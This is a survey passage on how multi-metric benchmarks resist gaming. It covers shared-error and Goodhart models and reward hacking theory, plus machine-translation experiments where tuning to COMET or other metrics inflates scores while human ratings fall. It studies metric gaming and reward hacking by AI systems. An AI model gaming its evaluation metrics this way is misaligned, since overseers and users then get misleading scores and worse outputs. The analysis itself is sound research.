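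The relative weights of tasks determine the winner only when the tasks produce different rankings. The coverage argument for multi-metric benchmarks requires metrics that can produce different rankings, but those differences make a single overall winner depend on somewhat arbitrary choices.

One of these choices is which tasks to include. "The Benchmark Lottery", a 2021 paper by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, found that choosing different tasks can significantly change which method looks best. Zhang and Hardt's noise test is closely related, because a task with almost entirely random answers contributes almost nothing to the ranking. When the organisers of a living benchmark replace a dataset, they may also change which method looks best.

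The choice of rule matters just as much for text generation. Colombo and colleagues applied the plain mean and two versions of Borda to nine collections of metric scores for summaries, translations, image descriptions and dialogue. The three rules produced three different winners in eight of the nine collections and never produced the same top three. Developers who can choose the rule after seeing the scores therefore have another way to come first without improving their system. HELM first used mean win rate because its metrics had different scales, but a new HELM leaderboard in 2025 used mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

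### Weights learned from human ratings

Researchers can learn the weights from human ratings instead of choosing them by convention. MetaMetrics, which Genta Indra Winata and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the weights of existing metrics until the combined score matches human preferences as closely as possible.

In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) measured how much such combinations can help. In their task, a language model rewrites one text in the style of another. Three people rated each result for style, factual accuracy, leakage (unwanted content from the style example) and usability, in ten languages. For each language and quality, the researchers trained a model based on decision trees to predict the ratings from the scores of one or more of 32 metrics. They tested it on texts left out of the training.

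They measured a metric's quality as (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E_H). E is the average error of the metric's predictions, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average rating, and E_H is the error of one annotator in predicting the consensus of the other two. A metric that predicts only as well as the average rating gets 0, and one that predicts as well as a typical annotator gets 1.

For style, the best single metrics reached 0.43, and a combination of all the metrics reached 0.78. For factual accuracy and leakage, combining metrics added little. Jangra and de Wynter explain that each metric captured only a small part of what people meant by style, while a few metrics already contained most of the useful information about content. No metric was important in every language, so a combination trained for one language may not work in another. The approach also needs many ratings. Jangra and de Wynter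 had about 1,000 pairs of texts per language, far more than in the small datasets on which Ryan and colleagues' learned weights did badly.

Close agreement with human ratings does not show that a combination of metrics would resist optimisation. The same nine language models wrote the training texts and the test texts, all before the combination existed. One of the metrics compares how often two texts use punctuation. If good imitations of a style usually have similar punctuation, a trained combination can reasonably reward that similarity. A developer who optimises the combined score could then copy the punctuation and little else, and similar punctuation would no longer predict a good imitation.

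## In theory, when do extra metrics make gaming harder?

The protection extra metrics give against gaming depends on how much their errors overlap, how strongly developers optimise the combined score, and whether the metrics leave out something readers care about. Simple mathematical models can treat these conditions separately, although real metrics only partly meet the models' assumptions.

### Shared error

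Suppose a developer has many versions of a system and scores each one with k metrics. Metric i gives a version the score sᵢ = q + eᵢ, its quality plus an error. Assume that quality and errors follow normal distributions with variance 1, that errors are unrelated to quality, and that the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the metrics make independent mistakes, and if ρ is 1, they make the same ones. The average of the k scores then has an error with variance

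v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Adding metrics shrinks (1 − ρ)/k towards zero but leaves ρ, the error that the metrics share.

When the developer picks a version for its high average score, on average 1/(1 + v) of that version's lead is real quality, because the average scores have a variance of 1 + v and quality accounts for 1 of that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general formula for very high scores, which gives the same share under these assumptions.

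| Number of metrics | Real share, ρ = 0 | Real share, ρ = 0.3 | Real share, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

With one metric, half of the apparent gain is error. Using five metrics with independent errors raises the real share of the gain to 0.83. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, five metrics raise it only to 0.57, and adding more such metrics cannot raise it above 0.59. Two metrics with independent errors therefore protect better against gaming than a hundred whose errors are this correlated.

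The effective number of metrics is 1/v = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so five metrics with ρ = 0.7 are worth 1.3 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine LLM judges was worth 2.2 independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at 3.5.

The model also applies to a developer who simply picks the best-scoring of 20 versions. If the standard deviation of quality is one point, then with one metric that version is on average 1.3 points better than a typical version, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.3 points. With five independent metrics, the improvement is 1.7 points and the overstatement is 0.3. With five metrics at ρ = 0.7, the figures are 1.4 and 1.1.

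Adding a less accurate metric to a plain average can lower the real share. If the two metrics' errors are independent, this happens when the second metric's error variance is more than three times that of the first. If the errors correlate at ρ = 0.7, it happens when the second metric's error standard deviation is only about 17% larger. Adding near-copies of a metric can also lower the real share. The average of three independent metrics has a real share of 0.75, but adding two near-copies of one of them lowers this to 0.69, because a single error now has three-fifths of the weight. AUTORANK is exposed to this risk because it uses three learned metrics.

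The results are worse if errors are related to quality. Metrics that use references can have this problem once systems write better than the reference writers, as most did in GEM's 2024 shared task. Suppose a metric's score falls by half a point for every point of quality, plus random noise with a variance of 1.75. The best-scoring of 20 versions will then be about 0.7 points worse than a typical version. If the developer averages five such metrics with independent noise, the best-scoring version will be about 1.2 points worse than a typical one, because averaging reduces the noise but keeps the bias.

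A benchmark can also use metrics as separate checks and reject any output that fails one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on incentives for personal AI agents, gives an optimistic bound for this design. If K checks each independently detect a false claim with probability s, and detection makes the claim unprofitable, then at most a fraction (1 − s)^K of claims can be profitably false. Five independent checks that each catch half of the false claims would leave about 3%, but if all five catch the same half, they leave 50%. False alarms also add up. Five independent checks that each reject 5% of good texts would reject 23% of them in total. The bound also assumes that detection is random, but a developer who can run the metrics in advance, as with GEM, can drop any trick that one of them detects.

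### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The shared-error model describes mild selection among ordinary systems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and distinguish it from three other ways optimisation can break the link between a metric and its goal.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with an imperfect metric, because selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind to counter, since developers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. With a single metric and the variances above, a developer should expect two points of a four-point lead to reflect real quality. Extra metrics reduce the necessary discount as long as their errors are at least partly independent.

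Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces texts unlike any the metric was tested on. For example, summaries might get better with length up to 100 words and worse after that, but a metric trained on short summaries would keep rewarding length. Extra metrics help if they fail on different texts. Low correlation between their errors on ordinary texts is only weak evidence of this, because they may fail together on unusual ones.

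Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer changes something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training on that reward model makes answers longer but no better. Adding metrics does not prevent this if they also favour length. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which affect their scores on two tests. Higher scores on both would not show that the students had learned more of either subject.

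In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals responds to the metric strategically. Manheim (2018) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that using several metrics can make gaming harder because they typically require different behaviour, so raising one gets in the way of raising another. But testing students in more subjects doesn't stop those who cheat on every test, and it may take more time away from teaching. Each new metric also needs its own protection, and a complicated combined score makes it harder for designers to predict how participants will game it.

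Even when metrics have independent weaknesses, a developer who tries enough tricks can still game the benchmark. Suppose each trick has an even chance of raising any given metric, independently of the others. Only one trick in 32 would raise all five metrics of a benchmark, but a developer who tried 1,000 tricks would find about 31 that did. With 20 metrics, only about one trick in a million would work. Adding metrics lengthens the search, but the number of tricks a developer can try matters as much as the number of metrics.

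### Extreme errors

Enormous errors are practically impossible under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a few texts may have errors far larger than the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when a reward has such errors. Its results are also relevant to metrics because, as Gehrmann argues, reward models and metrics both score generated text.

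In one model by Kwa and colleagues, a developer keeps only texts that score above a threshold and steadily raises the threshold. If the scoring errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the remaining texts approaches the average of all texts, because nearly every text that passes does so because of a huge error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

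Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, but this does not necessarily prevent gaming. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original but occasionally produces a text with an enormous score, and its average quality may be no higher. The proof does not show that training will find such a model.

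Optimising a metric can also make quality worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising a metric is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which the metric's largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest, so selecting for ever higher scores drives quality to its minimum. They suggest that combining several metrics could be key to reducing the problem, but leave how to do this to future work.

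Averaging metrics gives limited protection when their errors have heavy tails. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. The average of five independent errors exceeds a large x mainly when one of them exceeds 5x, which is 25 times less likely than a single metric's error exceeding x. But the probability still falls only as 1/x³, so strong enough selection would still fail. Using the lowest of the five scores is safer because all five metrics would need a huge error on the same text, and the probability of that falls as 1/x¹⁵. This advantage disappears if the metrics share the error.

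Capping scores also helps. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward with an upper limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart. AUTORANK similarly limits the lead a system can gain from any one metric. A developer can still game each metric up to the limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used random sequences of tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model, but found only modest scores. This is some evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for these reward models. But light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and they think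 that in practice errors probably do depend on quality. They did not test any translation or summarisation metrics.

### Qualities that no metric measures

The argument so far assumes that each metric measures overall quality with some error. But if every metric ignores faithfulness, averaging more of the same metrics cannot correct that omission.

Economists studied this problem long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. For instance, opponents of paying teachers by test results argued that teachers would focus on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

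In the simplest version, the worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2. The employer pays a bonus for measured results on task 1, and the best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on task 2 rises. The best bonus is smaller when the tasks compete for the worker's attention (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when they support each other (C₁₂ is negative).

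Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can have no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. A fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured effort, the builder can shift attention freely between tasks, and the builder will do some work without a bonus. For benchmarks, this suggests measuring the missing quality or, if nobody can, attaching less reward to high scores. GEM mildly reduces the reward by not naming a winner. Adding more metrics for a quality the benchmark already measures would not help.

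In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same idea to AI systems. They assume that an AI system, or the process that trains it, divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. They also assume that it responds partly to the metrics and partly to what users want. They prove that such a system will put too little effort into unmeasured qualities.

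The table shows a worked example with four equally important qualities and 100 units of effort. The level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives the metrics 80% of the weight and users' wishes 20%. Each quality has the same weight in its metric as it has for users.

| Qualities measured | Effort on each measured quality | Effort on each unmeasured quality | Total quality |
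|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 25.0 | – | 20.0 |

After the first metric, each added metric raises total quality but draws effort away from the qualities still unmeasured. A user who cares mostly about the fourth quality is worse off with three metrics than with one. The row without metrics is too favourable, because it assumes that developers would work just as hard without a score to aim at. Once all four qualities have a metric, adding a second one for fluency would lower the total from 20.0 to 19.2, because it would double the reward for fluency and draw effort from the other three.

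Wang and Huang argue that this distortion is inevitable because no evaluation can cover every quality that matters. Their proof does not show that the loss is always large. It also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve another, but the correlations between qualities in HELM suggest that it sometimes might.

The losses can be much larger when a system optimises for a long time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where people value a set of attributes, but the proxy, or stand-in goal, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually requires lowering others. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

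Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system optimises a proxy that is the sum of only revenue and engagement. The total can first rise to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the system raises revenue and engagement to 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so nobody can see the turning point from that score alone. If the proxy also included diversity, the final total would be 17.3, which is better than 14.1 but still less than 20.

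Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more pessimistic result. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed proxy eventually lowers total value below any chosen level. The proof assumes that raising any attribute far enough becomes either impossible or not worth the loss in the others. Adding attributes to the proxy does not prevent this unless it includes them all. Unlimited losses are implausible for a single text because its faithfulness cannot fall below zero, but a completely unfaithful summary may still be worthless.

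One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes constant while optimising the others, for example by rejecting any version of a summariser that is less faithful than the current one. This again requires someone to measure faithfulness. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes whose improvement is worth most. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include at the start, but not once all four values reach 5.

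This second remedy supports living benchmarks in theory, but only under demanding conditions. People must know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the system must not change much between updates. The system must also lower omitted attributes only when this frees resources for the measured ones. Without the last condition, it could do great damage for a tiny gain in its score, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

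### When is a metric impossible to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and the true goal hackable if the proxy ranks some behaviour A above another behaviour B while the true goal ranks B above A. If no such pair of behaviours exists, the proxy and goal are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never make the true result worse.

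They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Adding a second metric, for the bedroom, makes the proxy unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room that the proxy counts. With four equally important rooms, two metrics would not be enough, because the two omitted rooms together are worth more than either room that the proxy counts.

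Even a complete set of metrics can be hackable if the weights are wrong. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts them equally ranks cleaning the first two above cleaning only the third, although the third is worth more than both together. If the third room were worth 2 instead, equal weights would be safe.

The proxies in these examples are safe only because the robot has a few fixed options. Suppose the robot with the two-room proxy can also act at random, cleaning the attic 60% of the time and otherwise doing nothing. Switching to this from always cleaning the kitchen raises its proxy score from 0 to 0.6 but lowers its true score from 1 to 0.6, so the proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that in environments with finitely many situations and actions, if a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that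 rank all behaviour exactly as the true goal does and those that give all behaviour the same score. Adding metrics to a weighted average does not avoid this result, because the average is itself a single proxy.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that when choosing among a fixed, finite list of finished systems, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition. If each system is represented as a point, according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, a proxy can only rank the systems in the true order, in the reverse order, or all equally. The theorem does not show that any existing metric is safe, or how to find a safe one.

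Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single badly ranked pair of behaviours makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true goal under some reference behaviour, such as that of the model before optimisation, and it is hackable if maximising it leads to worse behaviour than the reference. In the shared-error model, five independent metrics raise the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.91. But that correlation describes the systems a developer starts with, and even a high correlation does not guarantee that the highest-scoring behaviour will be better than the original.

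## What happens when a system is tuned to one metric and judged by others?

Other metrics expose gaming only if they don't rise along with the metric a developer tuned to. If they also rise when people see no improvement, they give false reassurance. Most experiments that test this use machine translation, which has many metrics and plenty of human ratings.

### Early tests with COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for blind spots in COMET by using it to choose translations. Their model generated 100 candidates for each sentence, in both directions between German and English, and MBR decoding with COMET selected one. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, it selected a translation with the wrong year, "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980."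 In several such cases, most of the candidates had the right number or name.

When BLEU or chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) was used to choose the output, about 4.5% of the numbers in it were wrong. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed human ratings.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich introduced small changes into correct translations, such as replacing one digit or letter, and measured how far COMET's score fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 points when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a person's name, and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. BLEU and chrF++ tended the opposite way, so a lexical metric could expose this particular weakness. Retraining COMET on an extra 61,000 examples, in which translations with wrong numbers or names had lower scores, helped only partly.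 MBR with the retrained metric still got numbers right less often than MBR with BLEU.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) added human ratings of overall quality. In one experiment, COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, picked the best of 200 candidates. Professional translators then rated 300 sentences per test set from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the model's ordinary output first and the output picked by COMET-QE second.

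| Test set | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 36.0 → 29.8 | 63.9 → 59.9 | 0.738 → 0.746 | 0.580 → 0.601 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
| English–Russian, large model | 23.9 → 20.3 | 51.2 → 49.2 | 0.695 → 0.713 | 0.536 → 0.621 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| English–German, small model | 29.1 → 27.4 | 56.2 → 54.9 | 0.664 → 0.685 | 0.303 → 0.407 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| English–French, small model | 38.1 → 35.6 | 63.2 → 60.9 | 0.653 → 0.663 | 0.481 → 0.555 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

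COMET rose on every test set, but people rated the translations lower on all of them, though by a negligible amount on one. BLEURT also rose every time, even though it was not used to choose the translations. A developer who tuned to COMET-QE and checked with BLEURT would therefore have concluded that the system had improved. In a second study of the two large models, experts marked individual errors. Major errors in German rose from 139 to 204, and critical errors in Russian rose from 49 to 80.

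Fernandes and colleagues also tried MBR with COMET itself, which worked better. Human ratings rose on three of the four test sets, significantly on two. Together, the two methods give eight comparisons with the ordinary output. BLEURT rose in all eight, but human ratings rose in only three of them. BLEU moved in the same direction as human ratings in six comparisons and chrF in all eight, although several of the differences are tiny.

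Newer metrics have the same problem. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that using a single metric to choose translations did not generally improve them. In four cases, including Chinese-to-English translation using MBR with MetricX, people rated the chosen translations significantly worse than the ordinary output, even though other learned metrics had scored them significantly better. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects further translations that MetricX scores wrongly and reports that such errors lead to reward hacking when developers train on the metric.

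### Metric interference

The most detailed study of this problem is by Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, who gave metric interference a formal definition. A metric M usually computes a score M(x, h(x), r) from a source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference r. Under interference, the score becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r),

where M′ is a metric that has influenced the translation. M′ can be M itself or a metric whose scores correlate with M's for reasons other than quality. Interference is direct if M′ chooses among finished outputs, as in MBR, and indirect if it changes the model, for example by selecting its training data. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and they tested one case of each.

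For the indirect case, they trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One copy was trained on randomly chosen pairs, and each of the others on the pairs that scored highest on a QE metric. The table gives results for English–Chinese, using the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX.

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
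|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | **73.0** | 73.2 | 2.59 | **26.6** |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | **74.8** | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | **2.44** | 24.0 |

All three learned metrics score every model trained on filtered data above the one trained on a random selection, so filtering probably helped. But each metric gives its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so these scores can't show which filter is best. The selections hardly overlapped. Those made by xCOMET and MetricX shared only about 30 sentence pairs, while two random selections would share about 640. Metrics that rank ordinary texts similarly can evidently differ widely in which texts they rank highest.

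For English–German, checking a second metric was more useful. Training on data selected with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0 but lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6, COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2. Checking any one of those three would have revealed the problem.

Pombal and colleagues tested this directly with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. They generated 20 candidates per source text, applied MBR with four different metrics, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. The English–Chinese scores follow.

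| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | **44.46** | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | **88.38** | 72.55 | **81.95** | **87.95** | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 87.61 | **1.29** |
| MBR with chrF | **43.45** | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
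| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 |

In one translation direction, MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by more than a point. Without interference from the tuning, a lead of that size would mean that people prefer the leading system more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, but chrF, BLEU and BLEURT fell. A benchmark with all seven metrics would have shown this conflict, while one with only COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX would have shown a clear success. In the other three directions, MBR with COMET improved every learned metric, including BLEURT.

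Interference also affects LLM judges. Pombal and colleagues repeated the Chinese–English experiment with two judges based on small language models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Each judge gave higher scores to the output it had helped to choose, but both sets of output scored lower than greedy decoding on COMET and chrF. For example, MBR with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

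### Where the extra points come from

Averages over a test set do not show whether a metric rises slightly on every text or greatly on a few. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared two improvements text by text. The first was an ordinary improvement, from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to the 70-billion one. The second kept the smaller model but switched from greedy decoding to MBR with COMET. For each text, they plotted the change in COMET against the change in chrF.

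With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of texts. With MBR, they did so on about 63%, but on about a third of texts COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. The disagreement in the overall scores therefore comes from a minority of texts. MBR with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same way, though less strongly, so evaluating with a different learned metric from the one used in MBR reduces the bias but does not remove it.

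The shared-error model predicts this. With the same variances as before, each point a developer gains by selecting on one metric adds half a point of real quality and, on average, (1 + ρ)/2 points on a second metric, where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors. If ρ is 0.5, the second metric rises by 0.75 points, and a third of that rise is error.

The correlation between the two metrics' scores is also (1 + ρ)/2 in this model. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on different translations of the same source. That fits a ρ of 0.5, but it fits independent errors equally well if their variance is a third of the variance of quality. In that case the second metric would still rise by 0.75 points, but the whole rise would reflect better quality. Only human ratings can show whether two metrics agree because both are accurate or because they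 make the same errors.

The measured correlations are a poor guide in another way. The table combines Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese correlations with the changes that MBR with COMET produced on the same test set.

| Metric | Correlation with COMET | Change after MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.75 | Worse by 0.34 |
| MetricX | 0.69 | Better by 0.10 |
| chrF | 0.67 | Worse by 3.48 |
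| BLEU | 0.67 | Worse by 4.25 |
| xCOMET | 0.62 | Better by 0.68 |
| CometKiwi | 0.56 | Better by 0.72 |

A low correlation between two metrics is not a reliable sign that they are independent. Of the metrics compared, CometKiwi had the lowest correlation with COMET and BLEURT the highest, yet tuning a system to COMET raised its CometKiwi score and lowered its BLEURT score. A likely explanation is that COMET, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU all use the reference translation, which makes their scores similar on ordinary translations. CometKiwi does not use the reference but was trained on the same data as COMET, so it may share the errors that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding exploits. Organisers who want independent metrics would do better to tune a system to one metric and see which other scores rise with it than to correlate scores on existing systems.

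Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition for English–Chinese. They took four systems that had not used COMET and compared them first with GPT-4, which people rated best, and then with the larger Tower model, which had used MBR with COMET. The relation between COMET and human scores was distorted in Tower's favour, much as the relation between COMET and chrF had been. This comparison is less clean than the one with chrF, because GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than their use of COMET.

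### What a fall in lexical metrics shows

In these experiments, lexical scores usually fell when a learned metric chose the output. Lexical metrics also penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so the fall does not prove gaming. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading it can be in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They generated 1,000 candidates for each English sentence, chose German translations by MBR with various metrics, and hired professional translators to mark the errors. YiSi in the table compares words by their neural representations.

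| Output | BLEU | chrF | YiSi | BLEURT | Errors marked by people (MQM, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 34.3 | 62.5 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 57.7 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

MBR with BLEURT lowered BLEU by almost nine points and also lowered chrF and YiSi, yet the translators found significantly fewer errors. Anyone who used those three metrics as an independent check on BLEURT, the tuning metric, would have rejected a real improvement. The three metrics also score the human translation, which has by far the fewest errors, below the ordinary machine output. MBR with YiSi increased the number of errors people found, although the other metrics hardly changed.

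The size of a fall in BLEU does not show whether translations got worse either. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, BLEU fell by about six points for German when translations became worse, while in Freitag and colleagues' it fell by nine when they became better. The four-point fall in Pombal and colleagues' experiment could therefore mean worse translations, freer wording or both. They did not collect human ratings of those outputs, so their main table shows that the metrics disagree but not which are right.

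A fall in BLEU or chrF is best treated as a reason to read the outputs, starting with the texts where COMET rises and chrF falls. A check for wrong numbers and names would catch the errors that Amrhein and Sennrich found.

### Correcting the score

Switching to another metric may not remove the bias, so Pombal and colleagues propose a method, MINTADJUST, to correct the original metric. It relies on other metrics normally predicting COMET's score quite well, and on interference breaking this relation.

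The method has three steps and needs no human ratings. First, the evaluator takes translations from a system that did not use COMET and scores them with COMET and several other metrics. Second, the evaluator fits a statistical model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. Third, the evaluator gives the model the other scores of the system under suspicion and uses the predictions instead of that system's real COMET scores. Suppose ordinary translations with a certain set of other scores average 85 on COMET. If a translation chosen by COMET has the same other scores but a COMET score of 88, the method replaces 88 with 85.

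Pombal and colleagues tested this on 11 translation directions from WMT's 2024 competition, where Tower had used MBR with COMET. Their statistical model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX as inputs. They compared Tower with every other system and measured agreement with human judgments by soft pairwise accuracy, where 1 is perfect. They applied the 2024 version of AUTORANK to the same four metrics.

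| Method | Against all systems | Against three of the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AUTORANK | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AUTORANK applied to single texts | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

MINTADJUST has the highest accuracy in both columns, but it beats uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001 overall and 0.007 against the strong systems. It beats AUTORANK by more, 0.008 and 0.037. It also beats a translation version of MetaMetrics, which was trained on human ratings and reached 0.8080 overall. No other single metric did better than COMET, even though COMET was the one with a known bias. Using AUTORANK instead of COMET made the ranking slightly less accurate.

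The averages hide large differences between languages. For English–Japanese, MINTADJUST raised COMET's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60, but for English–Ukrainian it lowered it from 0.81 to 0.72. chrF had the lowest average but was the most accurate method in 4 of the 11 directions, including English–Japanese, where it reached 0.77. A lexical metric's value as a warning therefore depends on the language, and in some languages it can be nearly useless.

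Choosing better inputs helped more than the correction itself. MINTADJUST reached 0.866 when it used only reference-based metrics as inputs and trained on translations from all the other systems, compared with 0.834 for AUTORANK on the same metrics. But this was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so some of the gain is probably luck.

The method also has limits that better inputs would not remove. The evaluator has to know which metric a team used and needs translations from systems that did not use it. If the other metrics' scores are also distorted, the prediction will still be too high. At best, the method can restore the score COMET would have given without interference. If COMET does not penalize wrong numbers in ordinary translations, the corrected score will not penalize them either.

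### Reranking with up to 1,024 candidates

Some developers now take interference into account when they design an evaluation. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), Tan, Mitani and colleagues had Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes write up to 1,024 translations of each text, then used CometKiwi to pick the best. They cited Pombal and colleagues' work as their reason for not also evaluating with CometKiwi, and instead used two lexical metrics, four learned metrics that compare the output with a reference, and human ratings for one language pair.

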